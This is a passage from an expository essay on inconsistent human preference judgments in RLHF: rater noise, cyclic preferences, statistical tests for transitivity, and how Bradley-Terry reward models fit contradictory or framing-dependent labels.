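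Constructed preferences can also change when the wording stays the same, because the rater may think of different considerations the second time. One rater in PRISM scored a chatbot's neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and then 54. Perhaps the answer seemed balanced one time and evasive the other.

Ghafouri and his co-authors classified that case as a constructed preference. They classified 14 of the 44 PRISM cases this way and 25 as non-attitudes, based largely on the content. If they couldn't think of a plausible reason to prefer one score over another, as with the greeting, they called the scores non-attitudes. They put all 18 cases of generic conversation in this category. The classifications are reasonable guesses, but the repeated ratings don't confirm them, and the researchers acknowledge that the two causes can produce identical ratings.

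A rater can be consistent without answering the intended question. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, each may still answer repeated questions the same way. Asking them to explain a few of their choices would reveal the different interpretations.

### Fatigue and mood

Some contradictions may come from changes in the rater. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that stressful working conditions alter what raters reward. For example, a rater who has spent hours labelling distressing material might start to favour answers that offer quick emotional validation. The paper includes a plan for testing this hypothesis but doesn't report measurements of the effect.

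Its main argument is that pooling labels may not remove the effect. Moods that vary independently and push judgments equally in both directions only add noise. But if most raters are usually tired, and tiredness pushes them toward the same kind of answer, the bias stays in the average, as carry-over between cases does, and the reward model learns it.

Some participants in the kidney studies may have come to rely on fewer characteristics. Keswani and colleagues mention mental fatigue as one possible reason, but these participants may equally have worked out what mattered most to them. The data don't settle the question because the researchers recorded choices and response times, not tiredness or mood.

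Repeating a question soon after it was first asked could miss the effect of fatigue, since a tired rater may give the same answer twice. A better test would have raters judge the same items at the start and end of shifts, in random order, and record which way their answers change. If 10% of raters switch towards the more validating answer late in the shift and 10% switch away from it, the changes cancel out. If 15% switch towards it and 5% away, fatigue or something else about the late hours has raised the share choosing that answer by ten percentage points.

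### Adding repeats to a labelling project

Measuring how often raters contradict themselves is fairly cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, in a different session if possible and otherwise with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, 500 repeats at 50 cents each add $250 to a $5,000 project.

They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater. That is enough to catch someone who answers at random, but not to compare ordinary raters. If a rater's true disagreement rate is 20%, an estimate from 20 repeats has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. Pooling 500 repeats across the project reduces the margin to about 3.5 points, or somewhat more because many of the repeats come from the same raters.

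Many existing datasets never show a rater the same item twice, and other ways of estimating consistency can mislead. For PluriHarms, Ghafouri and his co-authors compared how much each person's harm ratings varied within a theme, such as self-harm or privacy, with how much a random selection of that person's ratings varied. They treated high variation within a theme as a sign of inconsistency. But requests within a theme differ in severity, so a careful rater who scores them differently will look less consistent than someone who gives them all the same score. A developer who removed raters on this basis could lose some of the most attentive ones.

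Repeated questions should also be of the same kind as those used to test for the effect. If they are mostly easy, like the kidney comparisons on which people almost never changed their answers, the noise level will look close to zero. Ordinary inconsistency on hard questions could then be mistaken for a framing effect.

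## Testing whether cyclic preferences are real or noise

Suppose a rater chooses answer A over B, B over C, and C over A. Her preferences may really be cyclic, in which case no set of scores can represent them. Or she may prefer A to C and have clicked on the wrong answer. Repeated judgments of the same pairs will average out slips, but a real cycle will remain. To tell the two apart, a developer has to know how many cycles ordinary error produces, and often needs far more judgments of each pair than a labelling project collects.

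### Three sources of cycles

One person can produce a cycle by going by different attributes in different comparisons. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, demonstrated this with gambles, including these five:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| A | 7/24 (29%) | $5.00 |
| B | 8/24 (33%) | $4.75 |
| C | 9/24 (38%) | $4.50 |
| D | 10/24 (42%) | $4.25 |
| E | 11/24 (46%) | $4.00 |

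Neighbouring gambles differ by 25 cents in the prize and about four percentage points in the chance of winning. Tversky displayed the chance as the shaded part of a disc, so this small difference was hard to see. Someone who ignores it will choose by the prize, preferring A to B, B to C, C to D, and D to E. But the difference between A's 29% chance and E's 46% is easy to see, so she chooses E over A, which makes her preferences cyclic. Psychologists call her rule a *lexicographic semiorder*. She decides by one attribute if the difference is large enough to matter, and otherwise by the next.

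Tversky screened 18 students, invited back eight whose choices showed signs of this pattern, and had them choose between the gambles in each pair 20 times. He concluded that some people violate transitivity systematically. Because he picked both the gambles and the participants to produce cycles, the experiment is weak evidence of how common cycles are elsewhere.

The same rule could produce a cycle in comparisons of chatbot answers. Suppose three answers get 80%, 85% and 90% of their facts right, and the less accurate an answer is, the warmer it is. A rater who picks the warmer answer unless the other is at least ten points more accurate will choose the 80% answer over the 85% one, the 85% answer over the 90% one, and the 90% answer over the 80% one.

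A group of consistent people can also produce a cycle. If three raters rank the answers ABC, BCA and CAB, the group prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each by two votes to one. None of the raters made a mistake, and asking all three again would give the same result.

Finally, error can produce a cycle when neither the rater nor the group has one. Suppose a rater's true order is ABC and her error rate is $e$. Three comparisons can come out in eight ways, and *Measurements of Rationality* lists the six that are transitive. The other two are cycles. The rater produces one of them if she gets only A against C wrong, which has probability $(1-e)^2 e$. She produces the other if she gets A against C right and both of the others wrong, which has probability $e^2(1-e)$. Adding the two gives the formula used earlier for chance cycles:

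$$P(\text{cycle}) = (1-e)^2 e + e^2(1-e) = e(1-e).$$

| Error rate | Share of triples that look cyclic |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% |
| 0.2 | 16% |
| 0.5 (coin-tossing) | 25% |

Pure guessing therefore produces a cycle only a quarter of the time, so a cycle rate of 15% is more than halfway from perfect consistency to guessing.

### How often majorities cycle

If three raters each pick one of the six possible rankings of three options at random, 12 of the 216 combinations (5.6%) produce a majority cycle. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) reports a simulation in which every mix of the six rankings was equally likely, and about 6% of the mixes had cyclic majorities. Both figures are for hypothetical raters. Agreement among raters makes cycles rarer, and if more than half of them share a ranking, the majorities can't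 cycle.

Liu and colleagues also prove a more dramatic result. When at least three raters rank $n$ answers, the chance that their majorities contain a cycle somewhere is at least

$$1 - c_1 e^{-c_2 n},$$

so it approaches certainty as $n$ grows. The theorem assumes that every rater has a complete ranking with no ties or cycles, and that raters draw their rankings independently from the same distribution. In the simplest version all rankings are equally likely. In the more general version, called the *Luce model*, each answer has a weight. A rater fills in her ranking from the top, and her chance of picking an answer next is proportional to its weight. The weights must stay within fixed limits however many answers there are. The theorem gives no values for the constants $c_1$ and $c_2$, so it doesn't tell a developer whether to expect a cycle among ten answers or ten thousand.

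Liu and colleagues conclude that reward models can't fully capture human preferences, but I think their theorem supports a narrower conclusion. In the Luce model, a randomly chosen rater puts A above B with probability $\lambda_A/(\lambda_A + \lambda_B)$, where $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_B$ are their weights. This is the Bradley-Terry formula, with the logarithms of the weights as scores, so the population of raters has no cycles. The cycles in the theorem appear because a panel of, say, five people is a small sample, and with enough answers of similar quality, some of its majorities will contradict the population's. Asking more people would remove any particular cycle, unless the weights are equal and the population has no majority.

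In real data, majority preferences can be only a few votes away from a cycle. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) uses a survey in which 303 students in Vienna compared six foreign universities in pairs. The majorities form a consistent ranking: London, Paris, St. Gallen, Barcelona, Milan, Stockholm. But St. Gallen beat Milan by only 140 votes to 135. If three students had switched to Milan, the majorities would have formed a cycle: St. Gallen over Barcelona, Barcelona over Milan, and Milan over St. Gallen.

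### The dispute over individuals

Psychologists still disagree about whether Tversky's participants had cyclic preferences. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, trace the controversy to his statistical analysis, which did not allow each participant to have a different true preference order. *Risky decision making* also suggests that the choices may have come from a mixture of true preferences, perhaps with errors added. For example, a person may prefer a big prize on Monday and a safe bet on Tuesday, but have a transitive order on each day.

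*Transitivity of preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) develops this idea into a model in which a person draws a transitive ranking each time she chooses. Suppose she is equally likely to draw ABC, BCA or CAB. Two-thirds of the time she will choose A over B, and she will choose B over C and C over A equally often, just as the three raters did. Her choices violate weak stochastic transitivity even though she never has a cyclic preference.

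The mixture model can't explain every cycle. Any single ranking agrees with at most two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so however the person mixes her rankings,

$$P(A \succ B) + P(B \succ C) + P(C \succ A) \le 2.$$

If choices come from a mixture of transitive rankings, the proportions preferring A to B, B to C and C to A can add up to at most 2. Three majorities of two-thirds reach that limit, while three majorities of 90% add up to 2.7 and so rule out the mixture model. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) explains that inequalities of this kind are a complete test of the model for up to five options.

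Choices can satisfy weak stochastic transitivity and still violate the mixture model. Suppose someone chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time, and A over C 60% of the time. Her most frequent choices follow the order A, B, C, but the probabilities of choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A sum to 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.4 = 2.2, which exceeds the model's limit of 2.

Regenwetter and colleagues reconsidered Tversky's data along with data from more than 20 other studies of people and animals. They found that mixtures of transitive rankings could account for most of the data and that unambiguous evidence of intransitive preferences was lacking. But the mixture model allows fairly strong cycles in the choice frequencies, so a good fit shows only that the data don't rule out transitive preferences.

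Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, make the case for real cycles. They designed lotteries around a known paradox, which a small example can illustrate. Each lottery pays one of three equally likely prizes:

- Lottery A pays 2, 4 or 9.
- Lottery B pays 1, 6 or 8.
- Lottery C pays 3, 5 or 7.

Lotteries A, B and C all pay 5 on average. If each pays out once, A pays more than B in five of the nine combinations of their payouts, and the same is true of B against C and C against A. Someone who always picks the lottery that will probably pay more therefore prefers A to B, B to C and C to A without making an error. In the experiment, cycles could be the most common pattern of preferences, even after the researchers considered whether transitive preferences with random variation explained the choices. They designed the lotteries to bring out cycles, so the result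 is better evidence that real cycles exist than that they are common.

Unstable choices need not be cyclic, either. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* reports on people with damage to a part of the frontal lobe. The researchers recorded 15 choices for each pair of items, tested them against the mixture model, and found that the preferences were unstable but transitive.

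For a developer, this dispute mostly affects what to do about cyclic choices. The reward model has to fit the same choice frequencies whether they come from changing moods or from a rule like Tversky's. But if a rater's choices are cyclic because she judges some pairs by accuracy and others by warmth, asking her to judge each quality separately may produce two consistent sets of choices.

### Moral cycles

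The philosophers Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels argued in the 1990s that "better than" may itself be intransitive. One of their arguments starts with, say, two years of torture. Four years of slightly milder pain seems worse, and eight years of pain slightly milder than that seems worse still. After enough steps, the pain is only a mild headache that lasts an extremely long time. If "worse than" is transitive, the headache must be worse than the torture, but the torture seems worse.

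Temkin's explanation resembles the one for the gambles because it also says that different comparisons call for different considerations. Duration matters a great deal when comparing two similar pains, but may not matter when comparing torture with a headache.

The main reply, defended by John Broome, is that "better than" is a comparative like "taller than", and comparatives are transitive because of what they mean. If so, at least one of the judgments must be false. The last one might be false, since nobody can really imagine a headache that lasts for millions of years. Or there may be a point in the series where no increase in duration makes up for the reduction in pain, even if people can't say where it is. Temkin's supporters can answer that the appeal to meaning assumes what they deny.

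This reply is about which judgments are correct, but raters may still share all of the intuitions. A team that asks whether a severe harm to one person is worse than a slight harm to many could therefore collect cyclic moral judgments that persist when raters answer again.

Data on moral choices between many options come from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people decide whom a self-driving car should spare. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, fitted a mixture of rankings to the public's choices among 50 kinds of pedestrian. The largest component, with 59% of the weight, ranks children and pregnant women above executives and criminals. The second, with 26%, favors law-abiding and high-status people, and the third has 15%.

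These figures don't measure how often preferences cycle. If 59% of people shared one ranking and made no errors, majority preferences couldn't cycle. A mixture like this can still violate strong stochastic transitivity. Suppose 60% of raters rank the options ABC and 40% rank them BCA. Then 60% choose A over B, everyone chooses B over C, and 60% choose A over C. Strong stochastic transitivity would require everyone to choose A over C, so a Bradley-Terry model can't fit the frequencies exactly, though it can put the options in the majority's order. Chawla and colleagues also note that their components lack independent validation, so the mixture may not correspond to three actual groups of people.

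### Counting circular triples

The simplest test is to count the cycles. It is enough to look at groups of three, because Liu and colleagues prove that if there are no ties, any longer cycle contains a cycle of three. If a rater compares every pair among $n$ answers, the count doesn't even require listing the triples. In a transitive triple, exactly one answer beats both of the others. An answer with $w$ wins does this in $w(w-1)/2$ triples, so the number of cycles is

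$$\frac{n(n-1)(n-2)}{6} - \sum_i \frac{w_i(w_i - 1)}{2}.$$

Four answers form four triples. If one answer wins all three of its comparisons and the others win one each, the number of cycles is $4 - 3 = 1$. That cycle consists of the other three answers, which beat each other in a circle.

The number of cycles means little until the developer compares it with the number that error alone would produce. Ten answers form 120 triples. A rater who has a perfectly consistent order but makes errors on 10% of comparisons would produce about 11 cyclic triples, and a rater who chooses at random would produce about 30.

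*Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) proposes using triples to measure an annotator's consistency without showing her the same item twice. This works if all cycles are errors, so the paper limits the method to tasks in which annotators apply the same criteria throughout. A broad question such as "which answer is better?" may not meet that condition. Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015), in a commentary on *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, criticise an "index of intransitivity" that other researchers had used to classify people, because it had no basis in a quantitative model of choice. A developer's cut-off, such as "reject anyone with more than ten cycles", has the same problem.

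Repeated comparisons can be used to estimate how many cycles error alone would produce. The share of cyclic triples should be half the disagreement rate, which is how often a rater's answers differ when a comparison is repeated, but only if every comparison is equally hard. Suppose a rater has a 20% error rate on A against B and on B against C, but only 5% on A against C, because those two are furthest apart. Half of her average disagreement rate is 12%, but error makes only 7% of such triples cyclic. A developer who uses the average will expect too many false cycles and could dismiss some real ones. It is better to repeat all three comparisons and calculate the expected rate for that triple.

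Repeating whole triples on a second occasion is even more informative, and the "true and error" models that Birnbaum uses are based on this idea. A rater with a transitive order and a 10% error rate on each comparison produces a cycle in 9% of triples, but produces the same cycle on both occasions in only 0.7%. A rater with a real cycle and the same error rate shows it on both occasions 53% of the time. The two occasions need to be far enough apart that the rater doesn't remember her answers.

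Position bias can also create false cycles. Suppose three answers are equally good, and A is shown before B, B before C, and C before A. If the first answer wins 73% of the time, as in the earlier example of a strong bias, 41% of triples will be cyclic, compared with 25% if each choice were a coin toss. Showing each pair in both orders prevents the bias from favouring one direction of the cycle.

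### Testing the frequencies

With many judgments of each pair, a developer can test whether the majority preferences form a cycle. All three majorities have to be real, so a simple approach is to require each one to pass a one-sided test at the 5% level. With 100 independent comparisons per pair, A must beat B, B must beat C, and C must beat A at least 59 times each. If the true majorities are all 60%, all three results will reach 59 only about a quarter of the time.

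Researchers usually start by assuming that weak stochastic transitivity holds and look for evidence against it. Finding none doesn't show that the preferences are transitive, because a small or noisy dataset will rarely provide such evidence even if the preferences are cyclic.

Toyoda (2026) reverses the test in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*. The new version starts from the assumption that weak stochastic transitivity fails, and confirms transitivity only if the data are hard to reconcile with that assumption.

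Suppose raters choose A over B, B over C, and A over C in exactly 60 of 100 comparisons each. These results are perfectly consistent with the order ABC. The test asks how much worse the best intransitive explanation fits. In that explanation, A still beats B and B still beats C, but A and C are tied. (If C ties with A and A beats B, then C should at least tie with B, but it loses.) The explanation therefore only has to treat the 60 to 40 result for A against C as an accident. The test statistic is

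$$T = 2 \times 100 \times \big[0.6\ln(1.2) + 0.4\ln(0.8)\big] \approx 4.03.$$

At the 5% level the statistic has to exceed 4.23, so the test doesn't confirm transitivity. With the same percentages, 106 comparisons per pair would be just enough. But observed percentages vary by chance. If the true majorities are 60%, a rough calculation suggests that about 220 comparisons per pair, or 660 in total, give an 80% chance of confirming transitivity.

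Toyoda proves that the same critical value works for any number of answers, although confirming transitivity gets harder as answers are added because every triple has to pass. In simulations with 60% majorities that included a cycle, the test never wrongly confirmed transitivity in 2,000 attempts at any sample size.

The theory requires independent comparisons and the same number for every pair. Toyoda leaves datasets with uneven numbers of comparisons, or none for some pairs, to future work. The Vienna survey meets neither condition, since each student judged many pairs and some answers are missing. Applying the formula anyway, as a rough guide, gives a statistic of only about 0.09, because St. Gallen's lead over Milan is so small. The majority preferences of the 303 students among the six universities contain no cycle, but the data are far from confirming that the same is true of the wider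 population.

Even a confirmed result would support ranking the answers but wouldn't show that the Bradley-Terry model is right, because the model also predicts the size of every majority.

### One judgment per pair

A typical preference dataset can't support these tests. If each prompt has only two answers, there are no triples to check. If each prompt has three answers and one judgment per pair, a cycle could reflect a real cyclic preference, disagreement between raters or a mistake, and the data can't show which. A transitive triple is just as ambiguous, because random judgments would produce one 75% of the time.

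A few more judgments don't help much. Three unanimous judgments for every pair give Toyoda's statistic a value of 4.16, still below 4.23. Confirming a cycle by the simple test would take at least five unanimous judgments for each of its three pairs. (The first figure is only a guide, since Toyoda's critical value comes from a large-sample approximation.)

A developer can get a larger sample by pooling prompts. For example, she could write a blunt, a balanced and a reassuring answer to each of 300 prompts and test whether the three styles form a cycle overall. But pooling prompts can produce a cycle, just as pooling voters can. If raters rank the styles one way for medical questions, another way for legal questions and a third way for questions about relationships, the pooled majorities may cycle even though no single prompt has a cycle. A reward model that reads the prompt can represent these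 preferences by giving the styles different scores for different kinds of question.

The most practical plan is to concentrate judgments on a few prompts. A team with 6,000 comparisons could use 660 of them on three answers to one prompt, judging each of the three pairs 220 times, rather than judging 6,000 different pairs once each. Testing whether an individual rater has cyclic preferences would require repeated judgments from the same person, and the more often she sees the same three answers, the more likely she is to remember her earlier choices.

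### Cycle rates for AI answers

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) notes that there is no curated dataset of intransitive human preferences. Part of the reason is that common ways of collecting human judgments cannot record cycles. A rater who ranks four answers at once has to place them in a linear order. *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* (2024) cites OpenAI's early RLHF work as an example of training data built from rankings.

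Votes have the same limitation. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) contains 1.3 million human preferences between long answers to questions. One of its main sources is preferences inferred from the scores of comments on Reddit and Stack Exchange. Each comment has one score, so if A outscores B and B outscores C, A must outscore C. The cycles in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* don't show how often people produce cycles either, because the paper constructs them by switching between criteria such as honesty and helpfulness.

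A developer who lacks a measured rate of cycles in human judgments can still estimate how many cycles noise would produce. In the study of people's own ChatGPT histories, participants gave a different answer on 32% of repeats. If all of these were reversals and all comparisons were equally hard, about 16% of triples would be cyclic by chance. This is a prediction based on ten people, not an observed rate, but it suggests that finding cycles in 10% or 15% of human triples wouldn't be evidence against giving each answer a single score.

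Researchers have measured the rate for *AI judges*, language models that compare answers in place of human raters. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) tested Llama 3 models on two public datasets, and Jahan and colleagues tested three newer models on long answers:

| AI judge | Reported rate of cycles | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, labelling the Nectar dataset | 2.0% | *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* |
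| GPT-4o | 4.7% | Jahan and colleagues |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 10.8% | *Pairwise or Pointwise?* |
| Llama-4-Scout | 12.2% | Jahan and colleagues |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 15.3% | Jahan and colleagues |

The rates aren't directly comparable, because they depend on which triples are counted. If 9% of all triples are cyclic, the rate is 23% among cases where the judge has already chosen A over B and B over C. The same restriction raises the rate for random choices from 25% to 50%. Jahan and colleagues exclude some triples as "not testable", so the rate for random choices may not be 25% on their measure. They illustrate their test with the pairs AB, BC and CA. If the judges saw the answers in that order, position bias could account for some of the cycles.

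*Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* treats most cycles from AI judges as noise. Removing them improved results in choosing answers, ranking models and training on instructions. These improvements are fairly weak evidence that the cycles were noise, because a method that needs a consistent ranking may work better without cycles even if they reflect real preferences.

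Chawla and colleagues tested the noise explanation more directly. They had seven language models make repeated choices about jokes, Moral Machine dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. They ordered the options by *Borda count*, an option's average chance of being preferred to the others, and fitted a rising curve that predicted each choice from the difference between the two options' Borda counts. Then they simulated data from this curve to see how large the violations of strong stochastic transitivity would be by chance. The real violations were larger in nearly every case and remained with the prompt wording and option order held fixed.

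Some of these violations of strong stochastic transitivity were cycles, though such violations need not be. One model chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. By contrast, Song and colleagues gave Tversky's gambles and similar ones to ten Llama 2 and Llama 3 models and found only 11 clear violations of the transitivity models they tested. All 11 were in versions fine-tuned for chat or instructions.

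Even a pattern that chance can't explain may not reflect a conflict of values. In the comparisons of city populations, the fitted mixture for DeepSeek-R1 14B included rankings that put Denver third among the 50 cities and another that put it 41st. Among triples that included Denver, 13.8% violated strong stochastic transitivity, compared with 5.7% overall. Denver's population is a matter of fact, so the inconsistency came from factual confusion. Human raters who compare answers on unfamiliar subjects could produce equally persistent cycles for the same reason.

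## What a Bradley-Terry reward model learns from inconsistent judgments

When raters contradict themselves or one another, the developer still has to give each answer a single score. Fitting the model produces the scores that best match the recorded choices overall, but it doesn't show whether those choices suit the formula. A simple condition determines these scores.

### Predicted wins equal observed wins

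Each comparison pushes an answer's score up or down with a force equal to the result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) minus the predicted probability of winning. Over all of the answer's comparisons, the forces add up to its observed wins minus its predicted wins, so the score stops moving when these are equal:

$$\sum_j n_{ij}\,\sigma(r_i - r_j) = w_i.$$

Here $n_{ij}$ is the number of times raters compared answers $i$ and $j$, and $w_i$ is the total number of comparisons that answer $i$ won.

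If an answer won 12 of its 20 comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model gives it a score that predicts 12 wins in total, but the predictions for each opponent can differ from the actual results. For example, if the answer won all ten comparisons with one opponent and two of ten with another, the model might predict about six wins against each.

Real reward models satisfy this condition only loosely. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* contrasts them with public leaderboards, one of which ranked 130 chatbots using more than 1.7 million comparisons. In a typical training set, each answer appears in only one comparison. If each answer had its own independent score, the winner's predicted wins would reach 1 only if its score lead were infinite. A neural network instead calculates scores from features that many answers share, so the examples below are better read as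 describing kinds of answer, such as blunt, balanced and reassuring ones, rather than individual answers.

### Random slips

Suppose the true Bradley-Terry scores of answers A, B and C are 1, 0 and −1, and raters click on the answer they didn't prefer 10% of the time, however far apart the two answers are. If a fraction $p$ of raters prefer an answer, a fraction $0.1 + 0.8p$ click on it. The share choosing A over B falls from 73% to 68%, as does the share choosing B over C, and the share choosing A over C falls from 88% to 80%.

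If raters see each pair equally often, the fitted scores are 0.74, 0 and −0.74. The gaps between the scores shrink but their order stays the same, because the slips pull every percentage towards 50% by the same proportion, so the answer with the most wins still has the most. This affects the trained language model much as a heavier penalty for departing from the original model would.

The order is less reliable when raters see some pairs much more often than others. Suppose answer X is four points better than Z, and raters compare it only with Z. Answer Y is three points better than Z, but raters don't compare the two directly. They compare Y with an answer one point below it, that answer with another one point lower, and that one with Z. If raters slip on 10% of judgments, each one-point gap shrinks to 0.78, so the model puts Y 2.33 points above Z. X's four-point lead shrinks to 2.05, because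 its win rate against Z falls from 98% to 89%. The model therefore ranks Y above X, although X is better.

### A cycle, and the pairs that raters see

Suppose raters' preferences form a cycle in which 70% choose A over B, 70% choose B over C, and 70% choose C over A. If raters see each pair equally often, each answer wins 70% of its comparisons with one opponent and 30% with the other, or half overall. Equal scores for all three answers predict the same overall win rate, so the reward model treats the answers as equally good and predicts 50% for every pair.

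Suppose 70% of judgments prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C and 70% prefer C to A, with each pair judged equally often. A Bradley-Terry model can't reproduce these percentages. Each score gap would have to equal the log odds of a 70% majority, which are 0.85, so the three gaps would have to add up to 2.54. But $r_A - r_B$, $r_B - r_C$ and $r_C - r_A$ always add up to zero. The best fit gives all three options the same score, with an average loss of 0.693, while a model that could store a separate percentage for each pair would reach 0.611. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) explains the problem with a similar cycle.

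A tie is arguably a fair summary of a perfectly symmetrical cycle. The trouble starts when raters see some pairs more often than others. Suppose they compare A with B eight times as often as they compare either one with C. For every ten comparisons, A wins $8 \times 0.7 + 0.3 = 5.9$. C wins half of its two comparisons, which puts its score midway between the other two. Setting C's score to 0, A's to $s$ and B's to $-s$, the condition for A is

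$$8\,\sigma(2s) + \sigma(s) = 5.9,$$

which gives $s \approx 0.34$. The ranking is now A, C, B, even though raters' preferences haven't changed. By symmetry, oversampling another pair puts the winner of that pair on top:

| Pair that raters see eight times as often | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 0.34 | −0.34 | 0 |
| B and C | 0 | 0.34 | −0.34 |
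| C and A | −0.34 | 0 | 0.34 |

An imbalance like this can arise unintentionally. If a language model writes A 47% of the time, B 47% and C 6%, and the developer pairs its answers at random, A will be paired with B about eight times as often as either is paired with C.

Further training then magnifies the result. Under Raheja and Pochhi's solution, a penalty weight of 0.1 turns A's lead of 0.34 over C into a factor of $e^{3.4}$, or about 30, in the odds of writing A instead of C. A language model that started by writing each answer a third of the time would then write A 97% of the time, even though 70% of raters prefer C to A. If the developer had oversampled B and C instead, the model would write B 97% of the time. With no penalty, the model would write only the top-scoring answer.

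Overall accuracy can hide the problem. The reward model with A on top agrees with 70% of the training choices between A and B but only 30% of those for the other two pairs. Its overall agreement is 62%, which looks respectable for human preferences. A developer who suspects a cycle should therefore check accuracy separately for each pair of answer types.

### Wording that the model can't see

How a change of wording can affect the reward depends on whether the reward model's input includes the wording. In the disease problem, 72% of people chose the sure option when they read about lives saved, and 22% when they read about deaths. If the input omits the wording, the model fits the overall percentage. With an even mix of wordings, support for the sure option is 47%, so its score minus the gamble's is $\log(0.47/0.53) = -0.12$ and the gamble scores higher. If 80% of the comparisons mention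 saving, support is 62%, the gap is +0.49, and the sure option scores higher. The order changes when the share of "saved" wordings passes 56%.

With a penalty weight of 0.1 and two options that start out equally likely, the language model would recommend the sure option 23% of the time after training on the even mix and 99% of the time after training on the 80/20 mix. The disease problem has an unusually large framing effect, but smaller effects can also change which option ranks higher. If an option gets 55% support under one wording and 45% under the other, as in the corrected average for framing studies, an 80/20 mix gives it 53% support and the reverse mix gives it 47%. After the same training, the language model would recommend that option 77% of the time with the first mix and 23% with the second.

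*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models* derives the Bradley-Terry formula by assuming that each rater adds her own bias to an answer's true score, and that the differences between these biases follow a logistic curve centred on zero. Biases that vary from rater to rater then only produce the randomness the formula already accounts for. But a wording that pushes every rater towards the same answer moves the centre of the curve, and the fit adds this shift to that answer's score.

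Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, tested what happens when a developer pools answers to two different questions. They used a public Anthropic dataset in which some raters chose the more helpful and honest response and others chose the more harmful one. They trained reward models on each set of labels separately and on both together. They then tested the models on 187 pairs of responses, one safe and one harmful, to *jailbreaks* (prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help).

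| Labels used for training | Jailbreak pairs in which the harmful response scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model fell between the other two on both measures. It scored the harmful response higher in a quarter of the pairs, even though half of its labels came from a question about harm.

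However, Siththaranjan and colleagues had to alter the data to get a real mixture of the two standards. In the original dataset, the helpfulness labels came mostly from innocent requests and the harmlessness labels from prompts that people had written to provoke bad behaviour, so a reward model could use the prompt to predict which standard applied. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the comparisons by the opposite standard. The experiment shows what can happen when the labelling instructions are hidden from the reward model, which was not the case in the original dataset.

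If one team labels medical prompts under one set of instructions and another team labels legal prompts under a different set, the reward model may learn a separate standard for each subject. The model's input doesn't include the instructions, but the subject of a prompt predicts which set the labellers followed.

### Wording that the model can see

If the wording is part of the prompt, the reward model can learn the framing effect, because the loss doesn't require two descriptions of the same facts to get the same scores. A model fitted to the disease problem would score the sure option 0.94 points above the risky one when the user writes about lives saved, and 1.27 points below it when the user writes about deaths. The model would predict the raters' choices accurately, so testing it on held-out choices wouldn't reveal a fault.

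Optimisation would then make the chatbot more sensitive to wording than the raters were. Suppose 55% of raters choose an option under one description and 45% under another. If the penalty weight is 0.1 and the starting model recommends the option half the time under both descriptions, the trained model recommends it 88% of the time under the first and 12% under the second, a gap of 76 percentage points compared with 10 among the raters.

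Balancing the wordings in the training data doesn't remove this effect, because the model can distinguish between them. To remove it, the developer would have to train on a single agreed verdict for both descriptions or penalize the model for scoring them differently. Either remedy requires judging that the descriptions are equivalent.

### Why the fitted order is the Borda order

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when there is hidden context and raters see every pair equally often, the standard fit ranks answers by Borda count, which is an answer's average chance of being preferred. The name comes from an election rule in which voters rank the candidates and each candidate gets a point for every rival ranked below them.

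The proof uses the fitting condition. Suppose A has a higher Borda count than B but its fitted score is no higher. The formula then predicts no more wins for A than for B against any third answer, and predicts that A beats B at most half the time. A's predicted wins therefore can't exceed B's. But predicted wins equal observed wins, and A has more observed wins, so A's fitted score must be higher than B's. This holds even if raters are inconsistent or have different values.

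The Borda order can differ from the majority's. The example below uses numbers from the paper, with descriptions of the answers added. A is a frank moral answer that 60% of raters love and 40% dislike. B is a mild answer that most people find slightly better than C, a stock reply. (The 10% who value B at only 1 are among those who dislike A.)

| Answer | Value to raters | Average value | Borda count | Fitted score |
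|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, frank | 10 for 60% of raters, 0 for 40% | 6.0 | 60% | 1.03 |
| B, mild | 3 for 90% of raters, 1 for 10% | 2.8 | 65% | 1.17 |
| C, stock reply | 2 for everyone | 2.0 | 25% | 0 |

A beats both of the other answers by 60 to 40 and has by far the highest average value, but B gets the highest score because it beats C by 90 to 10. With a penalty weight of 0.1, B's small lead in score more than quadruples its odds against A.

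If the developer removed C from the data, A would lead B by 0.41. So an irrelevant third answer can reverse the fitted order of two others, even though the formula assumes that it can't affect the choice between them. This happens because one set of scores has to fit all three percentages. It can happen even if nobody changes their mind when they see C, as they might with a decoy.

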